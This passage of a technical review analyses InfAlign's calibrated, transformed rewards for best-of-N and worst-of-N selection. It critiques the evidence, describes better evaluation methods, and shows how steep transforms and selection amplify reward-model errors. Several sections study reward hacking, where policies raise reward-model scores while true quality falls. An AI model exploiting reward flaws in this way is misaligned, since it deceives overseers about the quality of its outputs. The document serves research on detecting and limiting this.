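| Selection rule and task | Transform | Win rate compared with the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample, helpfulness and harmlessness | u | Higher at the same divergence |
| Single sample, summarisation | u | About equal |
| Best-of-4, helpfulness | e^(10u) | Up to 3 points higher |
| Best-of-4, summarisation | e^(10u) | Up to 8 points higher |
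| Worst-of-4, harmlessness | −e^(−10u) | Up to 5 points higher |

(The paper gives the gains as percentages, which most likely means percentage points.)

### Results for a single sample

The single-sample results are useful mainly as a check on the others. If training were exact, IPO would match the identity policy, and BOND and BoNBoN would come within about a percentage point of it. The lead on helpfulness and harmlessness must therefore come from how closely each method approached its target, not from a better choice of transform.

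Balashankar and colleagues attribute this lead to calibration, which they consider more robust to errors in the reward model. Their planted-phrase test only weakly supports this explanation, because ranking can't reverse the order of two responses. Other differences between the training procedures could also explain the lead.

Whatever its cause, this lead makes the results of the tests with best-of-N selection harder to interpret. If calibrated PPO is a better optimiser on some dataset, its policies may also win after best-of-4, even if the transform contributes nothing.

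### Best-of-N on helpfulness and summarisation

If training were exact and the response with the higher reward-model score always won, the win rate at a given divergence wouldn't depend on the task, so the gain would be the same for helpfulness and summarisation. At a divergence of 0.636 nats, the e^(10u) policy would beat the identity policy (IPO's target) by 7 points after best-of-4. The best reported gain is less than half of that on helpfulness and slightly over 7 points on summarisation.

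Using a separate judge could explain the smaller gain. Suppose the judge's preference is the opposite of the reward model's on a random quarter of comparisons. A win rate of W then becomes 0.75·W + 0.25·(1 − W). This halves the difference in win rate between any two methods, so a lead of 7 points shrinks to 3.5.

The same reasoning makes the 8-point gain on summarisation surprisingly large. The competing methods may have fallen well short of their own targets, or chance may have widened the gap at the point where the curves were furthest apart. Summarisation still gives the better evidence for the transform, because calibrated PPO had no lead there with a single sample, so the gain after selection is harder to explain as better optimisation.

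Balashankar and colleagues also tested other values of N. On helpfulness, e^(5u) worked better for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4, as expected from their integrals. Both transforms beat all rival methods at N = 2, 4 and 32, so a developer who guesses N wrongly may still benefit.

On helpfulness and summarisation, the gains were larger at N = 32 than at N = 4. Exact training at 0.636 nats shows the same trend, with e^(10u) ahead of the identity by 1.4 points at N = 2, 7 points at N = 4 and about 10 points at N = 32. A steeper transform might do even better at N = 32, but it would need more reference scores.

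### Worst-of-N on harmlessness

The reported gain of up to 5 points under worst-of-4 is larger than the transform alone should produce. With exact training, −e^(−10u) beats log u, which is roughly the target of BOND and BoNBoN, by only about 2 points at divergences between 0.2 and 0.6 nats. Calibrated PPO was already ahead on this dataset with a single sample, so some of the gain probably comes from whatever caused that lead.

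The strongest setting was t = −10, again as predicted from the integrals. Balashankar and colleagues also report an improvement over the rival methods at worst-of-32. The paper describes the worst-of-4 result as using calibration on each prompt's median reward, which is coarser than ranking a response against 100 stored scores, and doesn't explain how the two methods are related.

### GRPO with a similar number of samples

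Calibrated PPO and GRPO used similar numbers of samples in the comparison. GRPO ran for two epochs with groups of 100, which requires 200 scored responses per prompt. If calibrated PPO generates one response per prompt in each of its 80 epochs, it needs 180, of which 100 are for calibration.

Calibrated PPO with an exponential transform and GRPO had similar single-sample win rates, but calibrated PPO did better after best-of-4. GRPO kept its ordinary single-response objective, so this result mainly shows the advantage of training for the selection rule and doesn't show that stored ranks work better than groups.

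GRPO was also at a disadvantage because its groups were large and all came from a fixed policy. With groups of eight, as in the experiments of Takakura and colleagues, the same 200 responses would have allowed 25 epochs instead of two. A fairer test would draw groups from the current policy and give both methods a best-of-4 objective.

### Resampling until a response is good enough

The last InfAlign experiment used the rewind-and-repeat rule, which resamples until a response reaches the reference policy's 85th percentile. The slope rule doesn't cover this procedure, so the experiment tested whether the exponential transforms also work outside the conditions that motivated them. They again outperformed the rival methods on helpfulness.

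A calculation with exact policies at 0.636 nats suggests why:

| Policy | Chance that one draw passes | Average number of draws | Win rate after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 15% | 6.6 | 50% |
| log u | 48% | 2.1 | 54% |
| u | 53% | 1.9 | 56% |
| e^(10u) | 56% | 1.8 | 72% |

Training greatly reduces the number of draws. The choice of transform hardly affects that number and mainly changes the quality of the passing responses. The reference policy's passing responses are spread evenly between the 85th and 100th percentiles, and the identity policy's are only slightly better. The e^(10u) policy's passing responses are much more concentrated at the top of that range.

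Balashankar and colleagues measured both the win rate and the number of draws. The number of draws matters more to a developer who wants to save computation, and the theory gives little reason to prefer a steep transform on that measure.

### How strong the evidence is

Each reported gain is the largest gap between two curves, so random variation tends to make it too high. If two methods both have a true win rate of 85% and each is tested at nine divergences with 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.1 points for each win rate and 1.6 for the difference between two. If the errors are independent, the largest of the nine gaps in favour of a given method will average about 2.4 points. A reported gain of "up to 3%" needs checking against a figure like this. Comparing with the best of several rivals tends to lower the reported gain, because the best rival has probably been lucky too.

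In an earlier version of their paper, Balashankar and colleagues reported headline improvements of 8–12% for best-of-N and 4–9% for worst-of-N. The version published at ICML 2025 reports 3–8%.

The judge is larger than the reward model, but both come from the same family and learned from the same preference data, so they may share mistakes. If the annotators tended to prefer long or confident replies, both models could learn that preference, and the judge would also favour a policy that exploited it. The paper doesn't specify whether the reward model or the judge picks the best of the four responses. If the judge both selects and evaluates responses, the test leaves out the errors that a real selector would make.

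No humans rated the final responses. If human verdicts differed from the judge's on a random 22–24% of comparisons, the same rate as on the labelled pairs, the best gains would shrink from 3 to 1.7 points on helpfulness and from 8 to 4.2 on summarisation. Some of this drop would come from disagreement between people rather than errors by the judge. A bias shared by the reward model and the judge could have a larger effect, because it would favour some methods over others.

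The models are old by the standards of late 2026. The gain could be smaller with a current model, whose ordinary answers might already be close to the best that a reward model can recognise. It could also be larger, since a better reward model would identify the best responses more reliably.

Worst-of-N only approximates real attacks. It fixes each prompt and draws a few samples, whereas real attackers can reword a request, spread it over several turns or try thousands of times. In the earlier calculation at 0.193 nats, the −e^(−10u) policy gave a response from the reference policy's bottom tenth about once in 1,000 samples, so an attacker who drew 1,000 samples would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one. Also, a win under worst-of-4 means only that the trained model's worst response is less harmful than the reference model's worst, and both may be unacceptable.

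### Tests on other models

No direct replication of InfAlign-CTRL on newer models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest test is by Takakura and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026. They used the same Anthropic data to train Alpaca 7B, an open model from 2023, for a weighted mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used newer models for scoring: Qwen3 4B as the reward model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge.

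They trained each policy to a target divergence of 0.1 nats and tested it on 1,000 prompts. When a user could keep either the most helpful or the most harmless of four responses, their method gave a better trade-off between the two qualities than ordinary GRPO. Without selection, it had no advantage. They found the same pattern with best-of-8, and with best-of-4 on another model, Mistral 7B.

This result supports the broader claim that training for a selection rule helps when that rule is used. It doesn't test InfAlign's method, because non-linear GRPO has no stored ranks or fixed transform. The experiment also used best-of-N for both qualities, so it provides no evidence about protection against an attacker who keeps the worst response. As in the InfAlign experiments, the reward model and the judge came from the same family.

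The QRPO experiments by Matrenok and colleagues used calibrated rewards, but only for single responses. Neither study tests calibration, a steep transform and best-of-N together.

### Designing a better test

The most informative test of the transform compares e^(10u) with u in the same training pipeline, using the same reward model, data and optimiser. Every policy should then be tested under every selection rule. The main InfAlign figure shows identity policies with a single sample and exponential policies after selection. A developer also needs to know how the exponential policy performs with a single sample, because in theory it loses about six points in that setting at 0.636 nats.

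Policies also need to have the same divergence, and using the same β doesn't ensure this, so Takakura and colleagues adjust β during training. At each step, they calculate how far the measured divergence is from its target, as a fraction of the target, and limit this error to between −0.2 and 0.2. They then multiply β by 1 plus a tenth of the error. For example, if the divergence is 50% too high, β rises by 2%, and it doubles after 35 such steps. This is easier than training many policies and hoping that two of them have similar divergences.

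A developer can choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, to avoid selecting a setting that did well by chance. Matrenok and colleagues did this for QRPO and repeated the evaluation with three random seeds. They also checked whether their policies had learned to favour long answers by comparing each response's length with the lengths of the stored reference responses to the same prompt. This distinguishes a general preference for length from longer answers to prompts that need them. Calibration already produces the reference responses, so the check adds almost no work.

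Finally, one model should select the response and another should judge it, because a test that uses the same scores for both can miss a fall in quality. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one of the paper's reward models, the selected answer's score kept rising with N while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

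### Estimating best-of-N from one pool of samples

To measure best-of-N, we can draw N responses to a prompt, keep the best one and judge it. Doing this separately for N = 2, 4 and 32 takes 38 responses per prompt and gives only one selected response for each N. If we instead pool the 38 responses, we can average over all 703 possible pairs and all 73,815 possible groups of four. The groups overlap, so they are not independent, but the average is still less noisy than the result from a single group.

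There is no need to list the groups. If the pool has m responses with different scores, the response ranked k from the bottom is the best of a group of N whenever the other N − 1 members come from the k − 1 responses below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, and q_k for the judge's score of that response, the estimate is

Σ q_k·C(k−1, N−1)/C(m, N)

Schweisthal and colleagues use this method with an adjustment for repeated responses.

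Here is an example with six responses to one prompt and N = 3. There are 20 possible groups of three:

| Rank from the reward model | Judge's score | Groups of three in which it is selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 6 (highest) | 0.6 | 10 |

The estimated quality of best-of-3 is (0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10)/20 = 0.655. The same six responses give 0.55 for a single sample, 0.64 for best-of-2, 0.64 for best-of-4 and 0.60 for best-of-6. Quality peaks at N = 3 because the judge's ranking of the top three responses differs from the reward model's. In a real test, we would average each estimate over many prompts.

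Estimating a win rate after selection requires a pool of responses from each policy. The formula gives each response's probability of being selected from its own pool. For every pair of responses, one from each pool, we multiply the two probabilities together and weight the product by 1 if the trained policy's response wins, ½ if the judge declares a tie and 0 otherwise. The sum over all pairs is the estimated win rate. A judge that gives numerical scores, like the one in the InfAlign experiments, needs to score each response only once.

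### Adding a few human ratings

If the judge's scores are wrong, even a precise estimate will be wrong. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to correct the estimate with one trusted rating per prompt, which could come from a person. The rated response must be drawn at random from the policy being tested. The correction is the trusted rating minus the judge's score, multiplied by how many times as likely best-of-N is to return that response as a single draw is.

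Suppose a person scores the fifth-ranked response in the example 0.5, compared with the judge's 0.7. Best-of-3 selects this response in 6 of 20 groups (30%), whereas a random draw from the pool selects it one time in six. The ratio is 1.8, so the correction is 1.8 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.36, and the estimate for this prompt falls from 0.655 to 0.295. A correction this large is mostly noise on a single prompt, but averaged over many prompts, the corrected estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate.

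In simulations with an inaccurate judge, the uncorrected estimate for best-of-256 was wrong by 0.37 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. The correction reduced the average error to 0.003, and 94% of the intervals contained the true value. Its main drawback is lower precision at large N, because it gives very large weights to the few ratings of responses that best-of-N would select. The corrected intervals were on average 0.05 wide for best-of-8 and 0.46 wide for best-of-256.

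This would be a practical way to add human ratings for the values of N in the InfAlign experiments, particularly 2 and 4. For developers who also use the results to choose N, Schweisthal and colleagues recommend confidence bounds that hold for all the candidate values at once. Their cautious rule picks the N with the highest lower bound on the improvement over a single sample, and keeps N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The same kind of bound would suit comparisons of two training methods at several divergences, where the largest gap is otherwise likely to be an overestimate.

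## When the reward model is wrong about the top-scored responses

A reward transform for best-of-N gives most of the reward to the highest-ranked responses, and selection then picks from the top ranks again. This is risky because the top-scored responses tend to be the ones that the reward model overrates most. A high score can come from high quality, from an error in the response's favour, or from both.

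Ordinary noise in the scores reduces the gain from best-of-N but does not turn it into a loss. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, but higher scores still indicate better responses. A systematic flaw, such as high scores for confident false answers, is more serious when it makes average quality decline as scores approach the top of the ranking.

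### A flaw in the top 1%

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are worse than all the others, but the reward model scores them above everything else. We train exact policies at a divergence of 0.636 nats, as in the earlier comparisons, and use the same reward model to pick the best of four:

| Policy | Bad responses, one sample | Bad responses, best of four | Win rate after best-of-4, by the reward model | True win rate after best-of-4 |
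|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| log u | 4% | 15% | 80% | 69% |
| u | 5% | 18% | 83% | 69% |
| e^(10u) | 12% | 41% | 90% | 52% |

Training on e^(10u) makes bad responses 12 times as common, and selection then more than triples their share. The reward model scores these responses as wins, although they lose. To get the true win rate, we subtract the trained policy's share of bad responses from the win rate under the reward model and add the reference policy's share of bad responses. With this correction, the exponential goes from 7 points ahead of the identity to 16 points behind it.

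More samples make this worse. Best-of-32 returns a bad response 28% of the time from the reference policy, 80% from the identity policy and 99% from the e^(10u) policy. Even if only 0.2% of the reference policy's responses are bad in this way, the e^(10u) policy's lead under best-of-4 disappears.

The result depends on where the errors are in the ranking. If the same 1% of bad responses were spread evenly across the ranks, their share would stay at 1% after training and after selection, whatever the transform.

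Real training could also do more damage than calculated here. Exact training only reweights responses that the reference policy already gives, but a neural network can generalise from one overrated response to similar ones that the reference policy almost never produces. If these score higher than all the stored reference responses, they get the highest possible calibrated reward.

### Why calibration cannot repair the order

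Calibration preserves the reward model's order, so an overrated response keeps its high rank. Storing more reference scores only makes the estimate of that wrong rank more precise. A transform can't fix the order either, because it gives every response at a given rank the same reward, whatever its quality.

Calibration does remove the danger from extremely large scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. With such rewards, the expected score may grow without limit despite a KL penalty.

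Suppose the probability that a reference response scores above t is exp(−√t). Moving a small probability p onto responses that have probability q under the reference policy raises the KL divergence from that policy by at most about p·log(1/q) nats. Under a limit of 0.1 nats, a policy can give probability 0.001 to responses whose reference probability is e^(−100). These score at least 10,000, so they add at least 10 to the average. Under the same limit, it can instead give probability 0.0001 to responses whose reference probability is e^(−1000), which score at least a million and add at least 100. If the scores are errors, the policy appears to improve greatly while its true quality hardly changes.

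Best-of-N can't raise the expected score without limit at a fixed N, because it makes any response at most N times as likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that its expected score grows no faster than a power of log N, which in this example is (log N)². They also obtain a finite bound for training by replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. Both results limit the reward model's score but don't guarantee that true quality rises. A calibrated reward can't exceed 1, so its expected value can't grow without limit even with a KL penalty.

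Their experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on Anthropic's preference data, without selection afterwards, and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. To exaggerate extreme scores, they raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the order of responses, so calibration would have undone it. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties, the larger model's score generally rose and then levelled off.

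This is a reason for caution about steep transforms, since making the reward steeper was enough to cause the decline without changing the order. However, the power function is steep at both ends of the range, whereas e^(10u) is steep only at the top. The comparison of penalties is also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues used the same β for all of them and the Rényi divergences they tested are never smaller than the KL divergence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger penalty.

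### How selection magnifies errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse selection from a fixed policy in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They assume that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² over that policy's responses to a prompt, and compare best-of-N with a better target policy.

The result depends on coverage, which describes how well the sampled policy already covers the target's responses. Their coefficient C is the average, over the target's responses, of the target's probability divided by the sampled policy's probability. If the target always answers from the top tenth of the sampled policy's range, C = 10. A smaller C means better coverage. For true rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most

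C·log(1/ε)/N + ε·√N

The first term shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because selection can make a response N times as likely, so the mean squared error over selected responses can reach N·ε². With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.31 at N ≈ 440. At N = 10,000 it is about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Stronger coverage allows a much smaller N. If no response is more than C times as likely under the target as under the sampled policy, the first term becomes e^(−N/C). The top-tenth target meets this condition, and its sum is about 0.08 at N = 46. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss grows in proportion to ε·√N, apart from logarithmic factors, so a tighter proof could not remove the second term in general.

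Their theorems cover selection alone, but the step that produces the second term also applies to a trained policy. After training at 0.636 nats, best-of-4 can make a response up to 20 times as likely as under the reference policy with the identity transformation, and up to 58 times as likely with e^(10u). The reward model's mean squared error on the selected responses can therefore reach 58 times its mean squared error on reference responses. A reward model that seems accurate on reference responses may not be accurate enough for best-of-4 selection after training.

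In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the choice of reward model affected whether selection raised or lowered accuracy. They drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and selected one with each of four reward models. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, selection with the smallest reward model (1.4 billion parameters) reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer. Selection with the largest (7 billion) raised it by 13.1%.

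They also propose a softer selection method, which weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold and gives no weight to responses below it. They prove that its performance can't fall below a guaranteed level as N grows. On the same problems, it raised accuracy by 0.9% with the smallest reward model and 12.4% with the largest. They chose the best strength setting for this method but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N, so the comparison favours the new method.

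### Whether best-of-N is suboptimal

Huang and colleagues also conclude that best-of-N can be suboptimal even with the best N. When coverage is good only on average, the loss from best-of-N can be of order ε^(2/3), while their method achieves order ε. For ε = 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion by using different measures of error and performance. Their error measure, d, is the share of pairs of reference responses that the reward model orders wrongly, and their performance measure is win rate. The loss from reward errors is then at most of order N·d·log(1/d), in addition to a coverage term. They prove that no other way of selecting from the samples can improve on best-of-N with a well-chosen N by more than a logarithmic factor.

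The two results are compatible. In the difficult cases for average reward, rare responses have very high true rewards, and missing them lowers the average a lot but barely changes the win rate. The InfAlign objective is also a win rate, so Sriraman and Block's analysis is closer to it, although they study selection from a fixed policy.

Best-of-N can be nearly optimal at the right N but harmful at a larger one, because the error term grows with N. With d = 0.001, the error term is about 0.03 at N = 4 and 0.22 at N = 32, and it reaches 1 at around N = 145.

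### Finding the point where more selection hurts

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show how to find the right N from a set of trusted ratings. They convert the reward model's scores to ranks and estimate q(u), the average true quality of responses at rank u. The expected quality after best-of-N is the integral of q(u)·N·u^(N−1), so setting its derivative with respect to N to zero gives the equation for the turning point:

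∫₀¹ q(u)·(1 + N·log u)·u^(N−1) du = 0

In their illustration, quality is proportional to u¹²·(1−u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile. With the peak scaled to 1, a single reference response has an average quality of 0.19. Best-of-12 and best-of-13 tie for the highest average, 0.68, and the average falls to 0.27 by N = 100.

Training lowers the best N, the one at which average quality peaks. A policy trained on log u at 0.636 nats already raises ranks as much as best-of-4, so its best N is 3 instead of 12. For the e^(10u) policy, the best N is 2, and average quality there is only 0.49. A developer who finds the best N for the reference policy and keeps it after training will therefore be using too large an N.

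Expected quality can have more than one turning point as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose a response is good if its rank is between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.998 and 0.9995, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-N returns a good response is then 20% at N = 2, 2% at N = 10, 47% at N = 1,000 and 8% at N = 5,000. Their proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N. Their conclusion does hold if quality rises with rank to a single peak and then falls, as is usually assumed when the reward model overrates the top responses.

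One experiment tested selection alone, using 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post and reversing the reward model's order among the top 5%. It compared best-of-N with soft best-of-N, which favours high scores without always taking the top one. At the best temperature, soft best-of-N improved true reward by about 10% once N reached roughly 50. Finding that temperature required ratings from the true reward, which in practice would have to come from people or a stronger model.

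They also propose drawing a random number of samples, equal to one plus a Poisson-distributed count, and keeping the best. When ranks are uniform, this method's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for its average rank, which exact training on u achieves. With an average of 4.8 samples, it closely imitates the identity policy at 0.636 nats. A developer could therefore use it to check how such a policy would affect true quality before training it.

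### How much optimisation the preference data can support

More preference data makes the reward model more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward from m comparisons and a divergence of D nats:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(D, log(1 + 2pm)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses in their model that could answer a given prompt. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and that nobody knows the rewards when choosing which pairs to compare. Under this limit, divergence beyond log(1 + 2pm) can't increase the gain. Each doubling of the data supports at most about 0.7 nats more divergence. Increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit on the gain by only 37% when p = 1.

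In their experiments, the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true quality, and the same model labelled the training pairs. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in √(log m) explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in log m explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is right. For the larger models, √(log m) fit better.

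Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealised form of training, in which they reweighted 8,192 reference responses per prompt by the exponential of their scores instead of updating a policy. The results followed the same pattern as those for best-of-N. The researchers didn't apply best-of-N to the reweighted policy.

Selecting among a trained policy's responses adds to the divergence from the reference policy. If training alone produces a divergence of 0.636 nats, best-of-4 selection raises it to 2.0 nats after training on u and 2.6 nats after training on e^(10u). Best-of-19 and best-of-36 selection from the reference policy would produce the same divergences without training. Whether 2.6 nats is too much depends on p, which is hard to measure. With 44,000 comparisons, as in the InfAlign helpfulness data, the theoretical limit on the divergence the data can support is 11.4 nats if p = 1 but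 2.3 nats if p is one in ten thousand.

### Remedies and their costs

We can compare several remedies in the example with the flawed top 1%. All the policies have a divergence of 0.636 nats, and the opponent is best-of-4 from the reference policy, except in the last row, where both sides draw two samples:

| Change | Bad responses returned | Win rate by the reward model | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
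| None: e^(10u), best-of-4 | 41% | 90% | 52% |
| Smaller t: e^(5u) | 31% | 88% | 61% |
| e^(10u), flat above the 95th percentile | 24% | 87% | 67% |
| Return one of the best two at random | 24% | 80% | 59% |
| Smaller N: best-of-2 | 23% | 83% | 62% |

The reward model's column also shows how many points each remedy loses when the scores are right. A smaller t loses two points in that case and gains nine if the top 1% is bad. Balashankar and colleagues tested e^(5u) because it suits a smaller N, so their results don't measure how well it protects against a bad top 1%.

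Flattening the transform above the 95th percentile, so that every response there gets the same reward, works better in this example. Training then no longer favours the overrated responses over the good ones just below them. Flattening loses less than three points if the scores are right and gains 15 if they are wrong. The bad responses still become more common because they share the highest reward, and selection can still pick them.

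It is difficult to choose where the flat part should begin. A developer could keep the 100 reference responses that calibration already produces for each prompt, along with their scores. People could then rate the top-ranked and tenth-ranked responses for 200 prompts. If the top-ranked responses get lower ratings on average than the tenth-ranked ones, the transform should probably become flat before the 99th percentile. None of the studies discussed here trains a policy with such a transform.

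Soft selection acts after training, so a developer can adjust it without retraining. Choosing randomly between the best two of four samples is a small case of a rule from Sriraman and Block, which draws N samples and returns a random one from the top 1/M. They prove that the rule's guarantee does not weaken as N grows. The loss in the table is large because four samples leave little room to be selective. With 64 samples and M = 4, the program would choose randomly among the best 16.

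A different selection rule also needs a different transform. With many samples, the rule's selection density is M above rank 1 − 1/M and zero below it. For small departures from the reference policy, the slope rule gives a transform that is flat up to that rank and a straight line above it. This transform is much less steep near the top than one for best-of-64. The soft-selection experiments of Huang and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues used policies that were not trained with such a transform. Huang and colleagues name the joint design of training and selection as future work.

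Selecting with a different scorer can help most if its errors are different. If the second scorer overrates only half of the bad responses and ranks the rest low, best-of-4 from the e^(10u) policy returns a bad response about 23% of the time instead of 41%. If it ranks all of them low, the share is almost zero. But two reward models trained on the same preferences may have the same flaws, and running a second one takes more compute. Training also no longer optimises the policy for the scorer that will select its answers. This mismatch reduced the gains in the experiments of Chow and colleagues, though they used a group method, not a calibrated and transformed reward.

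A smaller N makes it less likely that an overrated response is selected and uses less compute per answer, but it also reduces the benefit of selection when the scores are right. It is the only remedy whose effect can be seen in tests of a transformed reward. The InfAlign gains on helpfulness and summarisation were still growing between N = 4 and N = 32, which suggests that reward errors had not yet outweighed the benefit, unless the judge favoured the same bad responses as the reward model.
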